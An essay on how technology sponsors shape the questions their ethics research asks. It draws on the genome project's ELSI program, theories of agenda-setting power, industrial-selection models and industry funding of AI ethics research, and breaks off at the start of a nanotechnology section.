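# How technology platforms set the boundaries of their own ethics inquiry

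## Technology platforms and the power to set an agenda

A technology platform is an organization that develops or promotes a technology and also sponsors inquiry into that technology's ethics. It may give grants to scholars, employ its own researchers, or hold meetings where experts and citizens give their views. In business, the term usually means a product that other firms build on, such as an operating system. The sense relevant to research ethics comes from European research policy, though the arrangement is also common outside Europe.

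Platforms take three main forms. From the early 2000s, the European Commission encouraged companies to form European Technology Platforms. These were industry-led networks with some university and public members, and each wrote a research agenda for its field. In a public-private partnership, a government and an industry body sign a contract to fund and steer research together, as the Commission and the European robotics industry did. In a company lab, one firm both funds and steers the research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, build AI models, sell access to them, and employ people to study what harm the models might do.

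Developers have good reasons to fund ethics research on their own technology, and the public has reasons to let them. Developers learn early what a technology will be able to do, they hold data that outsiders lack, and often nobody else offers the money. But they also stand to gain or lose from the findings. A sponsor might dictate the answers. Less obviously, it might decide what counts as an ethical question before research begins, and honest researchers might then faithfully answer the questions they are given.

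### The genome project's ethics program

Most of these arrangements descend from the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications program, or ELSI, of the Human Genome Project, the international effort that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In October 1988 James Watson, the project's first director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told a press conference that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. Nobody had expected this, according to *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* by Boyer and McEwen, who both later directed the program. McEwen has said the program was launched "almost as an afterthought", a phrase that its parent body, the National Human Genome Research Institute (2014), repeated on its website.

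*Adapt or perish* (2014) notes that the ELSI program almost immediately made NIH the largest public funder of bioethics in the world. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) recounts that ELSI grants began at 3 percent of the NIH genome budget and rose to 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other American sponsor, set aside a steady 3 percent after Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that a set-aside would signal whether people should take the department seriously. In 1993 Congress required NIH to spend at least 5 percent of its genome budget on ELSI. The program still runs, and had $23.53 million in fiscal year 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

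The Human Genome Project's ELSI program officially had two goals, which *We have never been ELSI researchers* (2014) quotes: to help people understand the implications of the project, and to define the main issues and develop policy options. The history of eugenics gave the planners cause for concern. American states had sterilized people on supposedly genetic grounds, and Nazi Germany had gone much further. A map of the genome would also make it easier for employers and insurers to discriminate. Watson's motives are less clear. Boyer and McEwen say he may have wanted to protect the project's funding, but leave the question open. Watson later said of the program, "It kept us from being attacked", which *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (2007) interprets as an admission that he had first seen it as a way to deflect criticism. He may also have worried about the harms.

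In 1990 NIH invited grant applications on nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, reproductive decisions, the use of genetic tests in medicine, past misuses of genetics, commercialization, and philosophical questions such as what counts as health. The list was broad and reasonable, but it omitted the question some critics considered most relevant, whether the genome project should receive so much money when other priorities also deserved it. Boyer and McEwen report these critics' complaint that the program's first list of issues had omitted it too. Congress could still have refused the money when it voted on it, but the world's largest public fund for bioethics had not invited anyone to study the question.

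In 1996 a dispute arose over how far the program could choose its own subjects. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioral genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the ELSI working group, resigned in February, citing interference in the group's budget and its position statements. Collins denied having stopped the group from expressing opinions, but conceded "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced Andrews for a time, asked why genome science should get 95 percent of the money and its social consequences 5 percent, and suggested an even split. An outside review then recommended moving policy work to a new committee in the health department. The remaining members resigned, and the group's advisory role had ended by 1997.

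Dolan and colleagues interpret the reorganization in terms of autonomy. Boyer and McEwen focus more on fit, arguing that the working group never had the reach to shape national policy and that the change let the program concentrate on research that could inform policy. The two accounts are compatible, and both show that a program that started with policy options among its goals was left with a narrower role.

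The program had some practical effect. In 1995 it emerged that most of the material for the first reference genome came from a single person. The scientists saw no great problem, because they had removed the donor's name. People in the ELSI community objected that someone might still identify the donor, which could expose both the donor and relatives to discrimination. The two agencies worked with researchers on a protocol to recruit more donors and obtain proper consent. Early ELSI work on discrimination also laid a foundation for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. This evidence comes from two former directors, who have a stake in the program's reputation, but the change in the protocol is documented.

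Other funders copied the design quickly. Canada had a version in 1992, the European Union in 1994 (under the name ELSA, with "aspects" for "implications"), and the Netherlands and South Korea in 2001. *From reading to writing genomes* (2025) describes ELSI as a template for funders in the United States and abroad. Funders often copied the idea of a fixed percentage too, and the Dutch government earmarked 4 percent of a €189 million genomics budget for such studies. A fixed share is easy to copy because a funder can write it into a budget before anyone decides what to study. Mody (2008) explains in *The larger world of nano* that American nanotechnology planners wanted a similar program partly because the original seemed to have headed off public concern about the genome project, which a program can do without asking the right questions.

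### Three views of power

The complaint about the missing question belongs to an older argument in political science about how to tell who holds power. In *Power*, a 1974 essay, the social theorist Steven Lukes sorts the positions into three.

On the first view, power shows in decisions. Around 1960, Robert Dahl studied a series of decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. For each one, he recorded who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed a rival's proposal, and whose proposal had failed. He counted the people with the highest share of successes as the most influential. Different people won in different areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Political scientists called this position pluralism.

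In 1960, E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias," meaning that any way of organizing politics favors some conflicts and suppresses others. In his words, "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." This does not require bad faith. For example, a council that meets on weekday mornings will hear little from people who work then.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned this into a theory in 1962, arguing that power has two faces. Dahl had looked at one of them. A person or group exercises the other by creating or reinforcing values and procedures that confine public debate to issues that do them no harm. Someone who controls the agenda in this way may never need to win a vote. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz defined a non-decision situation as one in which dominant values, accepted rules, existing power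 relations and instruments of force, singly or in combination, effectively prevent certain grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. They distinguished this from a decision not to act. If a council debates a smoke ordinance and votes it down, it has made a decision, and Dahl's method would record it.

Their example came from a study of a small American town, called Springdale in the study. The school administrators there had grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled its affairs by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. No official ever turned them down, and a researcher who went through the town's decisions would have found no trace of their grievances.

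In a 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz narrowed the idea of a non-decision. It now had to be a decision of some kind that suppressed or thwarted a challenge, and there had to be a grievance, voiced or unvoiced. Where nobody had a grievance, the analyst should presume consensus. Lukes objected that people may have no grievance because power has shaped what they want, or what they can imagine having. His third dimension of power covers these cases. The conflict in them is latent, between the interests of the powerful and the "real interests" of the people they exclude, meaning what those people would choose if they could choose freely.

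An analyst who appeals to people's real interests risks overruling what they say they want. Lukes answered that the people concerned must identify their own interests, under conditions of relative autonomy. He also argued that to say someone exercised power is to hold them responsible, so they must have been able to act differently and, if they did not know the consequences, able to find them out. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine without testing it properly meets this condition, but cigarette makers did not meet it before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful.

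Under the first view, the question about an ethics program is whose advice prevails when a board reviews a product. Under the second, it is which concerns reach the board at all. Under the third, it is whether people who learned about the technology mostly from its promoters ever came to think of their situation as a problem. The second question is the easiest to answer from documents, because calls for proposals, lists of topics and minutes survive. Claims about the third need much more evidence, and in most sponsored programs nobody has collected it.

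### Falsified findings, biased answers and ethics washing

Agenda-setting is easy to confuse with other failings of sponsored research. Suppose a genome agency pays for a study of whether employers use genetic tests against job applicants. If the researchers invent their data, another team can expose them by repeating the work. If they interview only employers who volunteered, the results will probably make employers look better than they are, and a better sample would correct this. If the agency puts the study in its brochures and carries on as before, it is ethics washing, which means using ethical activity to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct.

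Even if the data are sound, the sample is fair, and the agency changes its rules in response, researchers may never have examined whether patients would gain more if the sequencing money went to clinics, because no call for proposals included that question. Neither replication nor an audit of the agency's conduct would reveal the gap, since both start from the question the agency asked.

The project changed its conduct over the single donor, so "ethics washing" describes it poorly, even though Watson's remark about avoiding attack sounds like a confession. The complaint that the question of funding was missing does not depend on Watson's motives.

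Funders can set a research agenda without researchers changing their opinions for money. Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that scholars who study the ethics of new technologies tend to drift toward "comfortable, even trivial questions" and away from those likely to cause conflict. *Nanoethics*, a Bioethics Today blog post that quotes this testimony, defends the genome project's ELSI program, pointing out that it paid for work that could have embarrassed the project, such as studies of supposed genes for criminal tendencies. But the post's account of the funding resembles Winner's in one respect, because it describes people whose interests already suited the funder being able to do the work they wanted. Funding of this kind selects among honest scholars, so a reader who checked each of their papers for bias might find none.

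### How to observe something that did not happen

Pluralists had a serious reply. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event, infinitely many other things might have happened instead, so researchers need a way to decide which of these non-events matter. If the ones that matter are those a significant number of residents wanted and pursued, researchers using the New Haven method have a reasonable chance of finding them. If outside observers choose, they will choose according to their own politics. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, an analyst can't tell whether power held them back or the theory was wrong.

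Bachrach and Baratz conceded in 1963 that a non-decision cannot be observed directly, but they held that an investigator can find its ingredients, which are the latent issue and the values and rules that bear on it. They mostly described evidence that could be found rather than presenting it. Matthew Crenson supplied some in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes treats as the best available demonstration.

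Crenson wanted to know why many American cities had failed to make an issue of their dirty air. He first showed that neither the level of pollution nor the social makeup of the population could fully account for the differences between cities. He then compared two neighboring Indiana cities, Gary and East Chicago, which were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to control air pollution in 1949, and Gary did so only in 1962. When East Chicago passed its ordinance, it had several steel companies and no strong party organization, whereas Gary had a strong party organization and a single dominant employer, US Steel, which had built the town.

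In his account, US Steel mostly did nothing, because its reputation for power was enough. People expected the company to react badly, so they did not raise the issue of pollution. When activists finally did, executives agreed that pollution was terrible and took no position. One activist recalled wishing for a fight, since a fight might have accomplished something. Even the content of the eventual ordinance reflected the company's interests, although the company had taken no action on it. A researcher using Dahl's method would have recorded no victories for US Steel and might have concluded that it had no influence on the issue.

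Two cities prove little, so Crenson turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and was less likely to become one where industry stayed silent about it. He also found that issues affect one another: where business and industrial development was a local concern, air pollution tended to be ignored. This bears on any list of approved topics, because attention to one matter can crowd out another without anyone opposing it.

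The inference rests on several pieces of evidence. There was a harm, and good reason to think people would rather avoid it. A similar town had raised the issue much earlier. The company's position could have kept people quiet in an identifiable way, and the pattern held across a larger group of cities. Lukes says such inferences generally require a justified counterfactual (what people would have done otherwise) and a mechanism.

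This evidence is inconclusive. Gary and East Chicago differed in party organization as well as in company dominance, so comparing these two cities alone cannot separate the effects of the two factors. Lukes also makes his argument conditional on clean air not having cost people their jobs. According to one reader's summary of Andrew Hurley's *Environmental Inequalities* (1995), a study of pollution in Gary, everyone in the city during the 1940s put secure employment ahead of clean air and water. If so, the issue may have been missing because residents had weighed it and preferred the jobs.

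East Chicago also depended on steel, yet it acted in 1949. A preference for jobs over clean air may also be poor evidence that nobody exercised power, because companies could influence how large the risk to jobs appeared. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, an air pollution official in the same industrial region, who said in 1969 that sometimes a company had only to call a councilman and mention that "we could move this operation". Rules then went unenforced. Weigand was speaking of a later period and a different firm's plant, so his remark suggests how companies could exercise this influence but cannot settle what happened in Gary.

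### What an omission can prove

Polsby's infinity of non-events also applies to sponsored ethics research, because every inquiry leaves out almost everything. Whether a program has nine topics or fifty, it omits more than anyone could list. The omission of a question is therefore not, by itself, evidence that someone kept it out. The sponsor may have lacked money or competence, another body may already have been addressing the question, or the question may not have been worth asking.

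Gene patents show that what looks like a clear non-decision may have an ordinary explanation. The 1993 law explicitly named them as a subject for ELSI, and they were clearly a commercially sensitive topic for the genome project's promoters, yet the program had no major influence on patent policy for many years. Boyer and McEwen say that the program funded early studies but did not find a team that understood the science, law and economics together until after 2004. They are insiders defending their own record, but they may be right. To show otherwise, a critic would need what Crenson had: people with a grievance, a comparable program that took up the question, and an identifiable way in which the sponsor's position discouraged work on it.

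Several parts of a sponsored inquiry can set its agenda. The first is funding and access to data, which researchers need to pursue a question. The second is the list of named harms under which researchers apply for grants or testers record results. A harm on that list may still have to meet a further condition, such as being measurable or hindering the technology's adoption. A threshold then sets how severe or likely the harm must be before anyone is obliged to act. Consultation can reopen any of these choices if it includes the people who bear the harm and asks questions open enough to let them object, but the sponsor usually chooses both the participants and the questions.

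## How funding, data access and publication rules select the questions

A sponsor can change what a field studies, without altering any findings, by funding researchers whose questions or methods already suit it. The money lets them run more studies, publish more papers and train more students. The students pick up their teachers' questions, and some later edit journals or sit on grant panels. Eventually the funded questions become standard in the field, and a newcomer who chooses one may never have dealt with the sponsor.

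### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case of this kind from medicine. Cardiologists in the 1970s believed that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so a drug that suppressed them should save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed this idea, warned that the drugs might themselves kill, and his group tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks rather than years and cost far less.

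Drug companies funded research by Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more strictly, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, and his views were the same as before any company had paid him. By 1986 even researchers without industry money were judging the drugs by counting heartbeats. Then, in 1989, a large randomized trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in the trial, which suggests that the companies had not bought their opinions.

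To rule out the possibility that money had unconsciously swayed researchers, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers whose beliefs funding could not affect. Patients in the simulation recover 50 percent of the time without the drug and 45 percent of the time with it, so doctors should withhold it. In each round, every researcher tests whichever option looks better to them, then updates their beliefs using their own results and their colleagues'. But the researchers use different methods, and each method yields a slightly different success rate, drawn at random from around the true one, so with some methods the drug looks better than no treatment.

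A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate above 48 percent. Researchers run between 50 and 100 trials a round on their own, and the company adds 20 or 100 more. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone still there. The chance that the newcomer copies a given researcher equals that researcher's share of all the trials, so someone who runs twice as many trials as a colleague is twice as likely to be copied.

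The community was less likely to reach the right answer when methods varied more, even with no company involved. Company funding lowered its chances further, and more funding lowered them more. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company had nothing to choose between.

Public funding did not necessarily help. When Holman and Bruner's model included an agency that funded every researcher with more than a certain number of trials, the community became less accurate, because company-funded trials helped the company's favored researchers qualify. The agency improved accuracy only when it ignored those trials in choosing whom to fund.

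The simulation shows that selection can bias a field even when everyone in it is honest. It cannot show how often this happens, because Holman and Bruner chose the rule by which newcomers copy their busiest colleagues. Their case also concerns the selection of methods, not of questions. The cardiologists all wanted to know whether the drugs saved lives, so a good enough trial could correct them, but a trial cannot correct a field's neglect of a question.

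### A toy case with two questions

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates how funding selects questions. Suppose 100 honest researchers study software that screens job applicants. Fifty ask how to make it treat men and women equally, and the other fifty ask whether employers should use it at all. A company that sells the software funds only the first group. That group can therefore train more students, and it doubles in size each generation, while the second group trains just enough students to replace those who retire.

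After one generation, 100 of 150 researchers study the first question. After two generations, 200 of 250 do, and after three, 400 of 450 do, or 89 percent. Nobody has changed their mind or published a false result, and the second group still has 50 researchers. But a journalist who calls a researcher at random is now eight times as likely to reach someone who works on the first question as someone who works on the second.

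The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the funded group grew by 20 percent each generation, it would make up 63 percent of the field after three generations. The example also assumes that nobody switches questions. In practice, someone who spends years trying to make hiring software fair may well conclude that employers shouldn't use it.

### Evidence from technology research

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies already influence research in this way. They rely on examples, many from social media, and do not measure how common the practice is. One of their main concerns is "distraction science", research that may be sound and even important but draws attention away from a product's harms. Coca-Cola, for instance, has funded extensive research on the link between sitting too much and obesity.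 Sitting too much may well contribute, but people who hear mostly about exercise will think less about sugar.

The equivalent for a social media company is to study what users do instead of how the company designed the product. Facebook produced a study arguing that users contributed more to polarization than its algorithm did. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. The labels may work, but research on them does not address why the platform recommended the posts.

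Funding is only one possible explanation for this pattern. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point out that outsiders can get some data on what users share but hardly any on how platforms choose what to show them. Independent researchers might therefore study users because they can't get the data to study platforms. The examples Bak-Coleman and colleagues give cannot separate the effect of funding from that of data access.

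They also found that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, while only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledge its funding. These figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure, because one counts people and the other counts papers. They found more direct evidence in the authors who disclosed company funding and then declared no competing interests.

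Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, offer something closer to a measurement. They examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgments. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The true share is probably higher, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and companies also help with data and computing power. Papers with company funding received more citations:

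| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded papers. These percentages appear to be each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers in the group have at least 570 citations each. The ratio is misleading because the index grows more slowly than the number of papers, which favors small groups. Splitting the publicly funded papers at random into five equal groups would almost certainly give each group a higher ratio than the whole. Median citation counts are more reliable, and the median for company-funded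 papers is still almost twice that for publicly funded ones.

Company-funded research cites other company-funded work about 2 percentage points more than average, which the paper treats as evidence of insularity. By the same measure, the other two groups favor work from their own group even more.

The study does not establish that funding causes citations. Companies may pick researchers who are already successful, and they release widely cited tools, such as Meta's machine learning library PyTorch. The correlation between type of funding and citations is also weak, at 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas read this as funding accounting for 13.3 percent of the variance, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2 percent.

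Industrial selection requires only that funded researchers have more influence than others, for whatever reason, and the medians are consistent with that. But those medians cover all AI research, of which ethics is a small part. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59 percent of papers in top journals about ethical and societal implications had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

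Companies also help pay for the conferences where computer scientists present their work. A post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, lists the sponsors of 25 leading conferences between 2019 and 2021. The ten sponsors that supported the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, but no government agency or non-profit. A company that gave $50,000 or more to one 2021 conference on human-computer interaction was entitled to 34 benefits. Typical benefits for large sponsors include private meeting rooms and databases of attendees who are looking for jobs.

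Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, objected in a comment that Princeton CITP had presented no evidence of company control. He said that at every conference he had been involved with, registration fees covered the core costs and company money went to extras such as student travel grants. He also suggested that academics may instead be setting the companies' research agenda, since companies have hired so many professors.

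Dietterich is probably right about conferences, because a sponsor that pays for travel grants has little influence over which papers the organizers accept. His point about professors is more consistent with selection by industry than he suggests, since companies choose which professors to hire. He also made an exception for research on who gains and loses power from AI, where he thought academics must counterbalance industry.

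### Ethics programs with company money

In January 2019, Facebook granted $7.5 million for an AI ethics center in Munich. Two months later, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million program on "fairness in AI". Microsoft, Google and DeepMind helped fund New York University's AI Now Institute, and the Data & Society Research Institute started with a Microsoft grant. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, lists these programs in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) and argues that such work served a lobbying strategy.

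In Ochigame's argument, a government can respond to a technology in three ways. It can leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or ban some uses. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. Ochigame argues that talk of "fairness" and "bias" suits them because it treats the technology as something to adjust. In 2019, four American cities passed strict bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias.

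The name of Amazon's program, "fairness in AI", shows how this could affect the choice of questions. A proposal to make facial recognition equally accurate for all skin colors fits that name better than a proposal to study whether the police should use the technology at all. However, Ochigame does not say which proposals the program received or turned down, so the name is weak evidence of what it excluded.

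Ochigame has better evidence about the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and the Media Lab joined. In late 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement about a California bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of algorithms to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use these algorithms. The draft set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly. After objections, the staff added that many experts think no one should be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say".

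The academics openly disagreed and mostly lost. Robert Dahl's method would have recorded their defeat, so it was not a non-decision. Sales can't explain the defeat either, because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the large companies in the Partnership sold such algorithms to courts. Ochigame was a critic with commitments of their own. They had volunteered for a group that wants to abolish prisons, and they had left the lab because of Ito's financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The quoted emails support the account of the Partnership, but the larger claim, that most well-funded work on "ethical AI" follows the companies' agenda, rests on Ochigame's impression of the field.

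In one of Ochigame's stories, which closely resembles industrial selection, Microsoft had no need to change a researcher's interests because they already matched its own. Cynthia Dwork, lead author of a 2012 Microsoft paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness, told Ochigame that she had long been concerned about discriminatory advertising. She said managers encouraged her to work on it because Microsoft was developing an advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believes her intentions were honest.

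Research funded by companies doesn't always favor them. Princeton CITP describes Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, as one of the most vocal critics of the industry's hold on computer science.

Some ethicists extend the criticism to scholars who take no company money. They argue that academics have spent so much time on problems the technology industry creates that its products still determine what they study. A company releases a biased system, researchers look for ways to measure and reduce the bias, and public and charitable funders then direct their money to the same problem. In 2019, for example, two Danish foundations offered 100 million kroner for research on strengthening democracy in a data-based society. The critics see the same weakness in methods for building values into a design, which assume that the system will be built. They want researchers to start with the people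 AI harms most and ask who has power over them.

Their argument explains how an agenda could spread well beyond the people a company pays, but they do not measure how far it has spread. Researchers would also have good reason to study a biased system already in use, whoever built it, because the bias is harming people. A field that committed itself in advance to one side of a political conflict would also have an agenda, with its own omissions.

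### Philosophers inside the labs

By 2026 a growing number of AI labs were also employing philosophers directly, according to Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026) in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind. Shevlin's job title is "Philosopher". NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness* reports that the company hired him to work on machine consciousness and on readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

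The Week reports the usual suspicion of ethics washing, that philosophers make a company look serious about safety while remaining accountable to its investors. The choice of subjects may matter more. Someone whose job is to prepare for AGI can ask how people should live with it, but the job description already assumes it is coming. H. Mustafa Akyol makes a similar point in an essay that The Philosopher introduced in *Your Sunday Read* (2026). He worries that institutions turn thinkers into people who implement an established framework and no longer ask whether it is legitimate. So far this is mainly a worry, since a job description doesn't show what a philosopher says in meetings.

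Shevlin remains an associate director of a research center at Cambridge. His page, Shevlin (2026), also lists a $50,000 research gift from Google for work on AI, empathy and human-AI relationships. The page does not date the gift, so it may have come before or after his other ties to the company. There is no sign that the money changed his views. A company that supports scholars because they already work on such subjects is doing what the drug companies did with Morganroth, though nobody has shown that Shevlin's work is mistaken.

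Universities have begun to train philosophers for work at AI companies. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes a nine-week summer program that prepares graduate students in ethics and philosophy of science "to supply the skills that AI firms are demanding". The students will probably get useful training and better jobs, but they will also learn early which philosophical questions an employer will pay for.

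### Who holds the data

Money is of limited use to researchers who cannot get data. Social media companies know what each user saw and clicked on, and AI labs know what people ask their chatbots and how the chatbots answer. Outside researchers see only what they can collect from public pages, what users volunteer, or what a company releases.

For much of the 2010s, social media companies gave researchers broad access to data through interfaces that let outside software request it. They cut this access back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political marketing firm obtained private data on more than 50 million Facebook users. Privacy was a real concern, but access continued to shrink, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers widely used to follow posts, and X told some researchers to delete the data they had or pay $42,000 a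 month.

The terms of access to data can rule out a research question. Meta, for example, is sharing data on teenagers' use of its platform with four research teams through the non-profit Center for Open Science, but the teams may not request the specific content that the teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own researchers had already found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5 percent of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. The outside teams might show that heavy users are unhappier, but they cannot find out whether this kind of material is the reason. There are good reasons to protect what children look at, but the restriction excludes the question whatever Meta's motive was.

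Companies can also shape a study through what they do while it runs. In 2020 Meta worked with academics on experiments about its effects on the US election. Meta had to approve every design, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". During the study period, the company introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on the platform. The first publications did not mention these measures, so reviewers could not take them into account. The experiments may have correctly measured what happened in those months, but the period was unusual, which makes the results weaker evidence of how the platform normally affects voters.

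### Who may publish

Scientists at technology companies usually sign confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish. A company can use this power to publish selectively, even if every paper it releases is accurate. Facebook employees, for example, published evidence that removing certain hate groups had reduced hateful speech. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper from the company about a failed attempt, but they suspect that some attempts did fail. Without the full list of attempts, readers can't tell whether a published result is typical or the best of many.

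The best-known dispute over permission to publish ended in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company. She and colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots, and managers had asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said she had set conditions for staying and it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out in March 2021, and the dispute helped make it famous, so the question reached the public anyway. Nobody knows how many other employees chose safer subjects afterward.

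In 2025 four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents that, they said, showed the company hiding research on risks to children. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the employees said that Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm. They also said that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual reality headsets, because doing so might cause trouble with regulators. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors.

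These are allegations, and Meta's reply could be true of some deletions. The alleged legal advice would matter more than the deletions, because a deleted finding may survive in a copy or a witness's memory, whereas nobody can leak data that was never collected. Choosing not to collect it would come close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by a non-decision. Outsiders know of the alleged advice only because employees came forward.

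A 2026 case involved Google's conduct more than its research. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee says they left because the restrictions in Google's contract were even weaker than OpenAI's, and accuses powerful people and institutions of breaking their promises on AI ethics under pressure. The writer warns that readers can't verify the essay's descriptions of private conversations. The essay suggests that employees with ethical objections may be able to change little once a company has made a commercial decision, but it doesn't show that Google suppressed research.

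### What company money makes possible

Public and non-profit funders supported about half of the AI papers that Gnewuch and Ruas counted, five times as many as companies did. Defenders of company funding say that it pays for work nobody else will support, which is therefore an exaggeration for AI research in general, but more convincing for studies that need large numbers of people.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants. In every discipline, researchers valued such research more than their own practice reflected. They rated what held them back on a scale from 0 to 4, and lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3. Worries about careers and publication averaged only about 1. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost about $300,000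 after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

If tests on a model cost a few hundred dollars and tests on people cost hundreds of thousands, most researchers will test models, whatever a sponsor wants. Academic supervisors can also select questions. One doctoral student interviewed by Bo and colleagues, whose adviser cared mainly about improving benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the result look like ordinary AI research. The sample was limited because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, had few participants from industry, and probably interviewed people who already favored this kind of research.

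Company money can therefore add to knowledge without taking away from other research. In the toy case, paying for work on fairness does not in itself harm the fifty researchers who ask whether employers should use hiring software, but they lose out if public agencies, editors and journalists judge a question's importance by how many researchers study it. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, an agency made a similar mistake by rewarding researchers for company-funded trials.

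The other defense is that insiders can study things hidden from outsiders. Meta's staff could measure what vulnerable teenagers were seeing because they had the data, and an outside ethicist might not have known to ask. Bo and colleagues found that several interviewees distrusted AI companies' research because of its commercial motives, but that interviewees also valued the companies' usage data and the quality of their researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to separate universities from industry, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps their findings reach products.

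Insiders' knowledge helps the public only if it is shared, and past industries often withheld it. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice the damage to their workers' lungs, and Exxon's scientists predicted global warming very accurately from the late 1970s. These companies kept their findings to themselves, and the public waited decades for independent researchers to establish the scale of the harm. Yet a company that had to publish everything might decide to study less, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge. If the allegation about Meta's lawyers is true, fear of regulators has already led at least one company to study less.

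## Nanotechnology: dividing measurable risks from other social questions

Even a sponsor that funds research generously and publishes all of it must divide the work into categories. Each category usually gets a budget, an office and reviewers, so a researcher whose question fits none of them has to argue that it belongs. Suppose a company plans to make microscopic carbon tubes in a poor town that already has an incinerator and a chemical plant. A toxicologist can apply for a grant to study whether the tubes damage lungs, and a teacher can apply for one to explain the technology to local schools, but neither grant covers the question of why companies keep building such plants in that town.

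Nanotechnology programs in the 2000s divided their social research in a similar way. Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter about 1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter) across. Materials this small can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Promoters expected nanotechnology to bring stronger materials, faster computers and a new industrial revolution. The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 with $270 million, and by 2004 it was spending $961 million a year.

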